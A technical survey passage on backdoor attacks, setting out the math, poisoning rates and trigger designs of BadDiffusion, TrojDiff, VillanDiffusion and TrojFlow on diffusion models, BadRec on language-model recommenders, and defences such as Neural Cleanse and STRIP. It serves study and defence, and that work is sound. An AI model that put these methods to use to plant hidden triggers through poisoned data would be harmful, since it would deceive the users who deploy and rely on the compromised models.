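# Backdoor attacks on diffusion models and on recommender systems built on language models

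## Backdoors, image generators and language-model recommenders

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger makes the model produce the target, an output that the attacker chose in advance. On inputs without the trigger, the model performs its normal task about as well as a model with no backdoor. The attacker plants the backdoor before the model reaches its users, usually by tampering with the training data or the training procedure, and anyone who knows the trigger can then activate the backdoor.

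Researchers first developed backdoor attacks on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Since 2022 they have shown that the attacks also work on diffusion models, which generate pictures, and more recently on language-model recommenders, which choose the film or product a user sees next.

### The road-sign experiment

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard first example in *BadNets*. They considered a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and therefore pays someone else to train it or downloads a trained one. She tests the model on held-out examples and accepts it only if its accuracy is high enough, so the attacker has to deliver a model that passes her test and still misbehaves on command.

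The user has fixed the network's architecture, so the attacker cannot simply add a second network that detects the trigger and a switch that overrides the answer. The weights of one ordinary network must handle both normal inputs and the trigger. Gu and colleagues achieved this by poisoning the training set. They added the trigger to copies of some training images, gave the copies false labels and trained on the mixture. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has supplied or altered. In a first trial on handwritten digits, a rate of 10% was enough, and a single bright pixel in the corner could serve as the trigger.

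The road-sign trial used a network that sorts American signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On clean images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Stickers showing a bomb or a flower worked slightly better as triggers, at 94.2% and 93.7%. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it shows that a physical object can be a trigger.

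The averages obscure a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square as trigger and to 76.3% with the bomb. A user who checked each class separately would have had some reason to be suspicious, so whether the model passes validation depends on how careful the test is.

In the last convolutional layer of a road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. These neurons remained when a simulated user retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, which weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images but 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a network retrained from a clean original scored 70.2% on the same triggered images.

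Backdoors and adversarial examples both use an altered input to make a model fail, but only a backdoor attacker tampers with the model. To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for a small change to the input that fools an honestly trained network, and has to accept whatever pattern the search finds. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger first and then trains the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a fix for adversarial examples, because people build neural networks to pick out features of the input and react to them.

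Poisoning is a method that can also be used for cruder attacks than backdoors. Gu and colleagues point to earlier work by Shen and colleagues on collaborative training, where an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could make the model misclassify one class 99% of the time, which anybody with a validation set would notice. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, make a similar distinction for recommenders. Untargeted poisoning makes all recommendations worse, and targeted poisoning promotes a chosen item. Only the conditional form of targeted poisoning, which promotes the item just to users whose recent history contains a trigger, counts as a backdoor.

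### Attack success rate and clean performance

Backdoor studies report attack success rate and clean performance. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output. Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does its ordinary job on inputs without the trigger, and it is only meaningful when compared with the score of a model without the backdoor on the same inputs.

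In a hypothetical test on 1,000 ordinary pictures of signs, a classifier without a backdoor gets 900 right and a backdoored one gets 893 right, so the backdoored classifier's clean performance is 89.3%, a loss of 0.7 percentage points. A tester then adds the sticker to 200 pictures of stop signs. The backdoored classifier labels 180 of them as speed-limit signs, an attack success rate of 90%. The classifier without a backdoor makes the same mistake on 6 of the 200 pictures, or 3%, so the backdoor raises the rate by 87 percentage points. Some papers report this increase instead of the raw rate.

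Neither number is enough on its own to judge an attack. A classifier that labelled everything a speed-limit sign would have a perfect attack success rate, but nobody would deploy it because it would be useless.

The subtraction hardly matters for road signs, where honest errors of the right kind are rare. It matters more for recommenders. If a system picks one item out of ten at random, it lands on the attacker's item 10% of the time with no attack at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the poisoned and the clean model on identical triggered histories and count how much more often the target item appears among the top $K$ recommendations:

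$$\text{ASR@}K=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\mathbb{I}\big(T_j\in \text{Rec}_K^{\text{poisoned}}(H_j)\big)-\mathbb{I}\big(T_j\in \text{Rec}_K^{\text{clean}}(H_j)\big)\right]$$

Here $H_j$ is a user's history ending in the trigger, $T_j$ is the target item, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A score of 40 means the target entered the top $K$ in 40 more cases per hundred than without the attack.

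Generated images have no correct label, so they need other metrics. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, call the attacker's two goals utility and specificity. They measure utility with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). They measure specificity with the pixel-by-pixel mean squared error between the triggered model's output and the attacker's target image.

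### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) described the version that Chou and colleagues later attacked. It has a forward process that turns images into noise and a reverse process that the network learns.

The forward process takes a training image $x_0$ and adds a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ steps. Write $\beta_t$ for the variance of the noise added at step $t$, $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$. There is then no need to add the noise one step at a time, since a single formula gives the image at any step:

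$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\mathbf{I})$$

For example, if $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the noisy image is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased $\beta_t$ from 0.0001 to 0.02. At the last step, the original image has a weight of about 0.6%, so $x_T$ is effectively pure noise. This half involves no learning because the designers fix the schedule in advance.

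The network, $\epsilon_\theta$, learns to undo the damage. In each round of training the procedure draws an image, a step number and some noise, mixes them by the formula above, and asks the network for an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared error of the estimate:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2\right]$$

To generate a picture, the program draws $x_T$ at random and applies the following step from $t=T$ down to $t=1$:

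$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-c_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sigma_t z,\qquad c_t=\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$, and $c_t$ sets how much of that estimate the program subtracts. Dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ rescales the result, and $\sigma_t z$ adds a little fresh noise at every step except the last. Running a large network a thousand times is slow. A popular variant, the denoising diffusion implicit model, skips many of the steps and can leave out the fresh noise (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*). It works with a network trained in the ordinary way. Without fresh noise, the same $x_T$ always produces the same picture.

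The starting noise $x_T$ is thus an input to the model, even though no user types it, and an attacker can hide a trigger there. Chou and colleagues' BadDiffusion attack does this by changing the forward process for poisoned training examples.

### The parts of a text-to-image model

A plain diffusion model generates arbitrary images that resemble its training data. It needs more parts to generate an image that matches a prompt, and the common design comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They mainly wanted to reduce computation, since training the strongest models on raw pixels could take between 150 and 1,000 days on one graphics processor. They trained a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress images into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent representation, and ran the whole diffusion process on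 that grid. A decoder then turns the finished grid back into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion, the widely used open image generator, works this way.

The prompt enters through the text encoder, which turns words into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses an existing encoder, CLIP, which accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), several later models avoid that limit by using T5-XXL, a text encoder with 4.7 billion parameters.

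Cross-attention connects the encoded prompt to the image. Rombach and colleagues placed these layers throughout the denoising network, and each of them computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where $Q$ comes from the half-finished image and $K$ and $V$ come from the prompt, while $d$ is a scaling constant. For each region of the image the softmax yields a set of weights over the prompt's tokens, and these weights add up to one. The region then receives a mixture of the tokens' vectors in those proportions. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result as a soft alignment between the prompt and parts of the picture. The weights can also be drawn as a map, and in an example from *A-STAR* (2023) the map for "cat" lies over the cat and the map for "bird" over the bird.

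Early diffusion models used a U-Net, a type of convolutional network, for denoising. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux instead use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with separate weights for text and image tokens. Findings about a U-Net's internal workings may therefore not apply to them.

Many users also add an adapter, usually a LoRA, which leaves the large model's weights frozen and learns a small correction to them. A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, but LoRA can store its correction as the product of a 1,000-by-4 and a 4-by-1,000 matrix, which together hold only 8,000. People can therefore share an adapter as a small file and attach it to a model they already have.

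Each of these components can carry a backdoor. Truong and colleagues group the known attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the denoising network, the model that supplies the condition (the text encoder, for text prompts), or the personalisation method that lets users teach a generator a new subject.

### Recommenders that work with text

A recommender system takes a user's past choices and picks what to show next. Conventional systems give each item a number and learn a vector for that number from the behaviour of many users, so they can recommend *Titanic* without processing its title. With a large language model, developers can pose the task in words.

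Liao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLaRA*, put the user's history and a candidate pool, the list of items from which the recommender must choose, into one prompt. In shortened form a sample looks like this:

> The user has watched Titanic, Roman Holiday and Gone with the Wind. Which film comes next? Candidates: The Wizard of Oz, Braveheart, Waterloo Bridge, Batman & Robin. Name one.

The expected answer is *Waterloo Bridge*. LLaRA also inserts a vector next to each title. A conventional recommender learns this vector from viewing data, and a small projector network converts it into a form the language model can process. Training starts with titles alone and gradually adds the vectors.

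Because the recommender generates its answer as text, it can name a film that was never on the list. In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) tested an untampered LLaRA on a standard set of film ratings. LLaRA named a film from the list 94.7% of the time and the right film 41.1% of the time. Untampered recommenders often perform at about this level, so 41% accuracy is not a sign of sabotage.

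In *TALLRec*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2023) reduced recommendation to a yes-or-no question. Their sample prompt lists *The Godfather* as liked and *Star Wars* as disliked, then asks whether the user will enjoy *Iron Man*, with "No" as the expected answer. They trained a LoRA adapter for LLaMA-7B, an open language model, on a single consumer graphics card. On films, the system reached an AUC of 67.2 with 16 training examples and 72.0 with 256. AUC is the chance, here as a percentage, that the system scores a liked film above a disliked one, so guessing scores 50. No conventional recommender in the comparison scored above 55, but these systems depend on large amounts of behavioural data and had almost none here. Such small training sets also affect how one interprets an attack, since altering one example out of 16 poisons 6% of the data.

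Both designs put item titles directly into the prompt, and sellers write their own titles. Ning and colleagues exploited this in their attack, BadRec. They counted a success against LLaRA when the model chose the item with the trigger in its title, and against TALLRec when the trigger turned a "No" into a "Yes". Because these are different events, equal success rates on the two systems do not mean equal influence.

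### Recommenders that write item codes

Another line of work uses neither titles nor a candidate pool. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023) introduced TIGER, which gives every item a semantic ID, a short code learned from the item's description. An encoder turns the description into a vector, and a quantizer replaces the vector with a few entries from fixed codebooks. The first entry is the closest rough match, and each later entry encodes what the earlier ones missed. Items with similar descriptions therefore tend to share the beginning of their codes. *Pre-training Generative Recommender with Multi-Identifier Item Tokenization* (2025) follows TIGER with three codebooks of 256 entries each, plus an extra one to separate items that would otherwise have the same code. Three entries allow almost 17 million combinations, so a small vocabulary can cover a very large catalogue.

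The system then recommends items by continuing a sequence. It writes the user's history as a string of codes, and the model generates the next item's code token by token. Zhang and colleagues describe a last stage in which a beam search keeps several probable codes, and the program looks up the items they belong to and returns the best $K$.

*From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites evidence that compressing items by quantization noticeably changes which ones count as close neighbours. The paper also lists systems that tie the item codes to a pretrained language model. Not every generative recommender uses such a model, since some are small networks trained only on item codes. Zhang and colleagues built their recommender on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

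Semantic IDs are already in commercial use. Zhang and colleagues mention OneRec, a generative recommender used on large short-video platforms, and *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta also feed semantic IDs into more conventional ranking systems. If a model works only with these codes, an attacker cannot use a strange word in a product title as a trigger in the prompt. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the trigger is an item in the user's history, and the attacker plants it by adding invented histories to the training data.

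### Defences that came from classifiers

Chou and colleagues divide the older defences into those that detect a backdoor in a finished model, those that reconstruct its trigger and those that clean the model. Four methods that predate attacks on image generators recur in later work.

Neural Cleanse is a form of trigger inversion, which reconstructs an unknown trigger by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to clean images of any class. A label that needs a far smaller patch than the others is suspect, because a planted trigger acts as a shortcut to that label.

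STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends an incoming picture with several unrelated clean pictures and measures how much the predicted labels vary. They vary considerably for an ordinary picture, but a triggered picture tends to keep the same label whichever pictures are blended in.

Pruning builds on an observation like the one Gu and colleagues made, that some neurons respond only to the trigger. The defender runs clean data through the network, removes the neurons that stay almost inactive, and usually retrains the rest briefly on clean data to recover lost accuracy.

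ONION is a defence for text. It deletes the words of an input one at a time and uses a language model to measure how natural the remaining sentence is. If the sentence becomes much more natural without a word, ONION removes that word before classification. This works well against a nonsense word in an ordinary sentence, but everyday words and whole fluent phrases are harder to detect because deleting one word at a time improves the sentence much less.

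## Derivations and experiments with triggers in the starting noise

In BadDiffusion (Chou et al., December 2022), the attacker adds a trigger to a diffusion model's starting noise. The trigger, which can be a grey box or a stop sign, makes the backdoored model generate one fixed picture, such as a shoe.

Gu and colleagues attacked a classifier by putting a sticker on a road sign and giving the picture a false label. An attacker cannot reuse this method on a plain diffusion model, because it trains on pictures without labels. If the attacker only added pictures of grey boxes to the training set, the model would learn to draw grey boxes. Chou and colleagues instead changed the forward process for the poisoned examples.

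### A forward process that ends at the trigger

In the ordinary forward process, the picture fades until only noise centred on zero remains. For a poisoned example, Chou and colleagues begin with the target image and bring in the trigger as the target fades:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right)r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the target image, $r$ is an image that contains the trigger, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise as before. The weights of $x_0$ and $r$ always add up to one, so the mean of the noisy image moves in a straight line from $x_0$ to $r$.

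For example, suppose a pixel has the value 1 in the target and 0.5 in $r$. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, its square root is 0.5, and the pixel's mean is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, the mean is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and it approaches 0.5 as $\bar\alpha_t$ goes to 0. In the ordinary process, the mean would be 0.5 and 0.1 at the same two values of $\bar\alpha_t$, and it would approach 0.

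A single step of the altered process shrinks the difference between the image and the trigger a little and adds some fresh noise $z$:

$$x_t-r=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(x_{t-1}-r)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,z$$

This is the ordinary diffusion step with $x_t-r$ in place of $x_t$. The altered process is therefore an ordinary diffusion whose zero point lies at $r$, and the usual algebra gives its reverse step:

$$x_{t-1}=r+\frac{x_t-r-c_t\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sigma_t z$$

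The user's sampler, the program that runs the reverse process, does not contain $r$. It subtracts $c_t$ times the network's estimate $\hat\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and divides by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. Its result agrees with the formula above if the network outputs

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon+d_t\,r,\qquad d_t=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Chou and colleagues therefore trained the network to output $\epsilon+d_t r$ on poisoned examples and $\epsilon$ alone on clean ones. In the noisiest steps, $d_t$ is close to one half, so the network has to add about half the trigger to its estimate of the noise.

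To activate the backdoor, an attacker adds the trigger to random noise and runs the ordinary sampler. At every step, the network's estimate contains some of the trigger, which the sampler subtracts along with the noise. The target emerges because training always paired this mixture of trigger and noise with the target. If the starting noise contains no trigger, the network estimates only noise and the model generates a normal picture.

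The backdoor only works if the network can detect the trigger in the noise. A shift of 0.5 in one pixel is too small to detect, because the noise has a standard deviation of 1. But a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in three colours has 300 values, and shifting each by 0.5 gives a combined shift of $0.5\sqrt{300}$, or about 8.7 standard deviations. Random noise almost never contains such a pattern, so the backdoor stays inactive in normal use.

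### Measuring image quality and closeness to the target

Chou and colleagues imagined a user who downloads a model from a public repository and checks the quality of its pictures before using it. The usual check is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The tester runs real and generated pictures through Inception, an existing image classifier, and records a long list of features for each picture. The FID then compares the mean $m$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of the features in the two sets:

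$$\text{FID}=\lVert m_{\text{real}}-m_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(C_{\text{real}}+C_{\text{gen}}-2\,(C_{\text{real}}C_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows when the generated pictures differ from the real ones on average, and the second grows when they vary too little or in the wrong way. Two sets with the same statistics have an FID of 0. FID also depends on the number of pictures, so scores from papers that used different numbers of pictures are not comparable.

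If every pixel of the triggered output differs from the target image by 0.1, the mean squared error (MSE) is 0.01. This measure is useful only when the target is a single picture. If the attacker wants any picture of a horse, a tester needs a classifier to decide whether the output shows one.

### The BadDiffusion experiments

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion models that Google had released. One generates pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and the other, trained on CelebA-HQ, generates 256-by-256-pixel faces. They tested two triggers and five targets on CIFAR-10. On the faces, they used a pair of glasses as the trigger and a picture of a cat as the target.

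On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 5% was enough for most combinations of trigger and target after 50 passes through the training data, and sometimes after 10. The FID on clean noise improved at poisoning rates below 30%. At higher rates, the plain grey box trigger damaged the model more than the stop sign did. The face model needed a rate of 20%, and at 50% its FID was still about 10% better than the original model's.

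Chou and colleagues compared the backdoored models with the original downloaded models, which had not gone through the extra training. Any change in FID therefore combines the effects of the backdoor and the further training, so a better FID does not show that a backdoor improves a model.

The poisoning rate also means something different here than in the road-sign experiment, where Gu and colleagues' attacker needed only false labels on some pictures. In BadDiffusion the attacker also has to replace the forward process and the loss for the poisoned examples, so someone who can only slip bad pictures into 5% of another person's training set cannot carry out this attack. Chou and colleagues argue that an attacker can easily get the necessary control because people already publish fine-tuned versions of open models, such as Waifu Diffusion, a third-party version of Stable Diffusion.

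The hypothetical user accepts the model if its quality matches the figure in its description. But the attacker writes that description and could report a slightly worse FID. The check protects the user only if they have an independent figure for comparison.

### TrojDiff and targets with more than one image

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, blended the trigger into the noise instead of adding it on top. If $\delta$ is the trigger image, the starting noise is $(1-\gamma)\delta+\gamma\epsilon$. With $\gamma=0.6$, their usual choice, it consists of 40% Hello Kitty and 60% noise. This keeps the values in roughly the range that the model expects. They also tried a nearly white square in one corner as the trigger. Writing $\mu$ for $(1-\gamma)\delta$, their altered forward process is

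$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\mu+\gamma\epsilon)+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$$

The trigger comes in earlier than in BadDiffusion. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, a pixel with a target value of 1 and a $\mu$ of 0.5 has a mean of 0.93, compared with 0.75 in BadDiffusion. Both means end at 0.5.

A more important difference is that Chen and colleagues' attack requires the attacker to run a modified sampler that contains $\mu$ and $\gamma$, whereas BadDiffusion needs only altered starting noise during sampling. Chen and colleagues trained the network to estimate only $\epsilon$, even on triggered examples, so its output contains no trigger for the ordinary sampler to subtract.

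The attack has three kinds of target. The model can produce pictures from a class that it already knows, such as horses, or from a class that is absent from its normal training data, such as handwritten eights. It can also reproduce a single picture, in this case Mickey Mouse. Chen and colleagues tested all three on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of faces that they used at 64 by 64 pixels. With the Hello Kitty trigger and the model of Ho and colleagues, they found:

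| Target | CIFAR-10: FID on clean noise | CIFAR-10: triggered output | CelebA: FID on clean noise | CelebA: triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model with further training) | 4.60 | – | 5.88 | – |
| A known class (horses; smiling faces with heavy make-up and a slightly open mouth) | 4.74 | 90.1% success | 5.44 | 96.9% success |
| Handwritten eights | 4.78 | 99.3% success | 5.67 | 99.2% success |
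| One picture of Mickey Mouse | 4.59 | MSE 0.00001 | 5.62 | MSE 0.00001 |

The clean model in the first row was fine-tuned on clean data, which makes it a better baseline than the original downloaded model. On CIFAR-10, the FID of the model with the horse backdoor was 1.56 higher than the downloaded model's 3.18, but only 0.14 higher than the fine-tuned clean model's. On CelebA, all three backdoored models in the table scored slightly better than the clean one, which suggests that changes of a few tenths can come from chance in training.

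The success rates depend on the classifier that judged the pictures. It recognised only 90.0% of real horse photographs from the test set, so the 90.1% success rate for horses is about as high as could be expected. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a clean model should also generate a horse about 10% of the time, and the backdoor added roughly 80 percentage points. A clean CIFAR-10 model is very unlikely to generate handwritten eights, so almost all of the 99.3% success rate for that target is due to the attack. The white square was less reliable for horses, at 79.3%.

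Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of trigger in the noise. With only 10% Hello Kitty, the success rate for horses dropped to 83.4%, and the model sometimes generated pictures of other classes. This fits the explanation that the network has to distinguish triggered noise from ordinary noise, which gets harder as the trigger becomes weaker and the two look more alike.

### VillanDiffusion and other samplers

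Chou and colleagues designed BadDiffusion for a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) showed why the attack works poorly with samplers that don't add this noise and extended it to cover them.

They described generation in continuous time, where the sampler follows a differential equation instead of taking a fixed number of steps. The network's output enters the equation with a weight of

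$$\frac{1+\zeta}{2}\,G^2(t)$$

where $\zeta$ is 1 for a random sampler and 0 for a deterministic one, and $G(t)$ depends on the noise schedule. In a deterministic sampler the output therefore has half the weight. To remove the same amount of trigger, the network's estimate has to contain twice as much of it. A network trained with BadDiffusion always supplies the amount for the random sampler, and on a deterministic one this leaves part of the trigger in place. VillanDiffusion includes $\zeta$ in the loss, so the attacker has to decide during training which type of sampler the backdoor is for.

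Chou and colleagues also allowed for other noise schedules by using a general trigger weight that rises from 0 to 1. Their framework covers both the model of Ho and colleagues, in which the picture fades as the noise grows, and score-based models, a related family that keeps the picture at full strength and adds enough noise to hide it.

The researchers tested seven samplers in nine configurations on CIFAR-10, and poisoning about 10% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed. On CelebA-HQ the attack succeeded at 20%, but the FID rose by about 25% to 85%. This is much worse than in the 2022 experiments, where a face model with a 50% poisoning rate had a better FID than the original. The researchers believed that longer training would reduce the damage, but at the reported levels, a user with an independent FID figure could have noticed it.

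They also reported successful attacks on score-based models and on a latent diffusion model. They ran these experiments only once because of limited computing resources, whereas the main CIFAR-10 results are averages of three runs.

Finally, VillanDiffusion covers models that take a prompt, where the attacker can use words as the trigger and leave the starting noise alone. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1-4 to generate the target whenever the caption contained the trigger. They used a small LoRA adapter and did not change the text encoder. The invented word "mignneko" worked on both caption collections, one about faces and one about Pokémon. The trigger "anonymous" worked on the face captions but poorly on the Pokémon captions. Adding it to the Pokémon captions hardly changed the text encoder's output, so the model received nearly the same input with and without the trigger.

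### A common form for the altered process

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, noticed that the three attacks on noise fit one equation, which they needed for a method that reconstructs unknown triggers:

$$x_t=a\,x_0+b\,\epsilon+c\,r$$

The coefficients change with $t$. The trigger's weight $c$ must be 0 at the start of the forward process, where the image is the target, and 1 at the end, where the trigger has replaced the target. For TrojDiff, $r$ is the blended trigger $\mu$.

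| Attack | $a$ (target) | $b$ (noise) | $c$ (trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ | $1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ |
| TrojDiff | $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | $\gamma\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ | $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ |
| VillanDiffusion | From the model's schedule | From the model's schedule | Any function from 0 to 1 that the attacker chooses |

Anyone who has the model can work out $a$ and $b$ from its noise schedule, except for TrojDiff's $\gamma$, which Mo and colleagues treat as part of the trigger. The attacker chooses $c$ and can keep it secret, but near the end of the process $c$ is close to 1 in every version, so a defender has less to guess there.

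### TrojFlow and straight paths

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, which makes the attack simpler. Qi and Xu (2024), in *TrojFlow*, attacked a version called rectified flow. Its training connects a noise sample $x_1$ to a picture $x_0$ by a straight line:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

The network learns the velocity along the line, $x_1-x_0$. The sampler generates a picture by starting at $t=1$ and following the estimated velocity back to $t=0$.

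For a poisoned example, the attacker puts triggered noise at one end of the line and the target at the other. If a pixel is 0.5 in the triggered noise and 1 in the target, the velocity is −0.5, and following it backwards for the full unit of time leads from 0.5 to 1. The attacker need not design a trigger schedule or change the loss formula, and the ordinary sampler works for both clean and triggered noise. The method places no special requirements on the noise at the start of the line, so the trigger needs no correction term.

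Qi and Xu trained a model on CIFAR-10 and then added the backdoor. The clean model had an FID of 4.19, and the backdoored ones had FIDs between 4.46 and 4.83. Precision, the share of generated pictures that look like real ones, fell from 89% to between 78% and 83%. The clean model did not receive the same further training, so part of this drop in quality may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

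With horses as the target, TrojFlow succeeded 94.1% of the time with a Hello Kitty trigger and 91.6% with a white square. Qi and Xu compared the first figure with the 90.1% that Chen and colleagues had reported for TrojDiff, but this does not show that TrojFlow is more reliable, because the two groups used different classifiers. Qi and Xu's classifier recognised 99.1% of real horses, while Chen and colleagues' recognised only 90.0%. TrojFlow's success rate was therefore about five points below its classifier's rate on real horses, while TrojDiff's roughly matched its own classifier's rate.

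In another experiment, the trigger was one particular sample of random noise, which looks like any other sample. The MSE was 0.024 for a single target image, roughly 2,000 times TrojDiff's error, and 0.044 when the model had to learn ten pairs of noise samples and target images. An MSE of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15 per pixel value, so the copies were noticeably less exact than TrojDiff's. All these measurements come from a small model for 32-by-32-pixel images. Qi and Xu did not test Stable Diffusion 3 itself.

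### Who supplies the triggered noise

These experiments show that an attacker who controls training can hide a second image source in a diffusion model with little or moderate degradation of its normal output. They provide much less evidence about how anyone would use the hidden source against another person.

In normal use, a random number generator supplies the starting noise, and the user can at most choose its seed. The backdoor will therefore never activate if the attacker only uploads a model and waits. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can run a special sampling procedure, and Qi and Xu assume that the attacker provides the sampling program and can change its initial noise. But an attacker who controls that program could also make it return the target picture directly, without any backdoor in the model. The backdoor mainly makes the interference harder to find, because the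 program would contain only an unusual choice of noise and no copy of the picture.

An attacker could also activate the backdoor in private. VillanDiffusion mentions that a model's owner could use a trigger as a watermark to check whether someone else's model is a copy. It also mentions using a backdoor to produce biased training data on a large scale. The victims would then be the people who later train on the data, and the attacker would still have to produce the pictures and get them accepted.

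### Triggers in a user's picture

The missing step is easier when the model edits pictures, because the user's picture is part of the input and can already contain a trigger when the user finds it. In inpainting, the user supplies a damaged or incomplete picture and the model restores it. In image-to-image generation, the program adds noise to the user's picture and the model turns the result into a new one.

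BadDiffusion trains the model on the trigger in ordinary pictures as well as in noise, because the image $r$ in its forward process is a clean picture with the trigger pasted on it. Chou and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of damaged pictures, and the model produced the target whenever the picture contained the trigger. They repeated the test for VillanDiffusion with blurred pictures, pictures with lines across them and pictures with a box missing, and the attack again worked, with various samplers.

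*I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that a backdoor of this type does not require a diffusion model, by attacking networks that remove noise from photographs or increase their resolution in a single pass. These networks have no forward process to change. They train on pairs of an input picture and a correct output, so the attacker can simply replace the correct output with the target for triggered inputs. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, which Jiang and colleagues compute in advance so that it pushes even the clean network's output towards the target.

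They also describe a less obvious target. The backdoored network returns a photograph that looks properly cleaned but contains a pattern that makes a separate image classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker does not need access to that classifier. A company could install an untampered classifier and still get wrong results because it used a backdoored network to prepare its pictures.

In *Gungnir*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the style of the user's picture as the trigger instead of a visible pattern. The starting noise remains ordinary. They made the poisoned examples by redrawing photographs in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1 and Realistic Vision v4.0 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

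Zhang and colleagues first tried ordinary training on pairs of a styled picture and the target, but this failed to plant the backdoor and damaged the model. They then changed what the network had to output for styled pictures, so that each step would remove the current image and bring in the target. The model then generated the target for every input, styled or not. By their account, this happened because the image is almost entirely noise early in generation and has no recognisable style, so the network learned to treat the noise itself as the trigger. They solved this by training the backdoor only on the last part of the generation process, where the style is visible.

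In one comparison, Gungnir produced the target in 61.5% of triggered cases, TrojDiff in 90% and VillanDiffusion in 99.5%. Some loss of reliability is not surprising, because Gungnir's trigger is a painting style, which varies from picture to picture, unlike a white square. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the model's difficulty in preserving the input picture's style while generating the new one.

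The style trigger does not require an attacker to supply special noise, but users would activate the backdoor by accident. People upload pictures in the style of Van Gogh for innocent reasons, and Zhang and colleagues found that asking for the style in a text prompt also activates the backdoor. Enough complaints about the same unexpected target picture could expose the attack. A rarer style would reduce such accidents, but fewer users would then activate the backdoor unless the attacker could get them to upload a suitable picture.

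## Experiments with trigger words in text-to-image models

Most backdoor attacks on text-to-image models use a word, a phrase or a single character in the prompt as the trigger, because users supply the prompt themselves. Everyone who uses Stable Diffusion enters a prompt, and many people paste in prompts that someone else wrote, while few choose their own starting noise.

### One prompt on its way through the model

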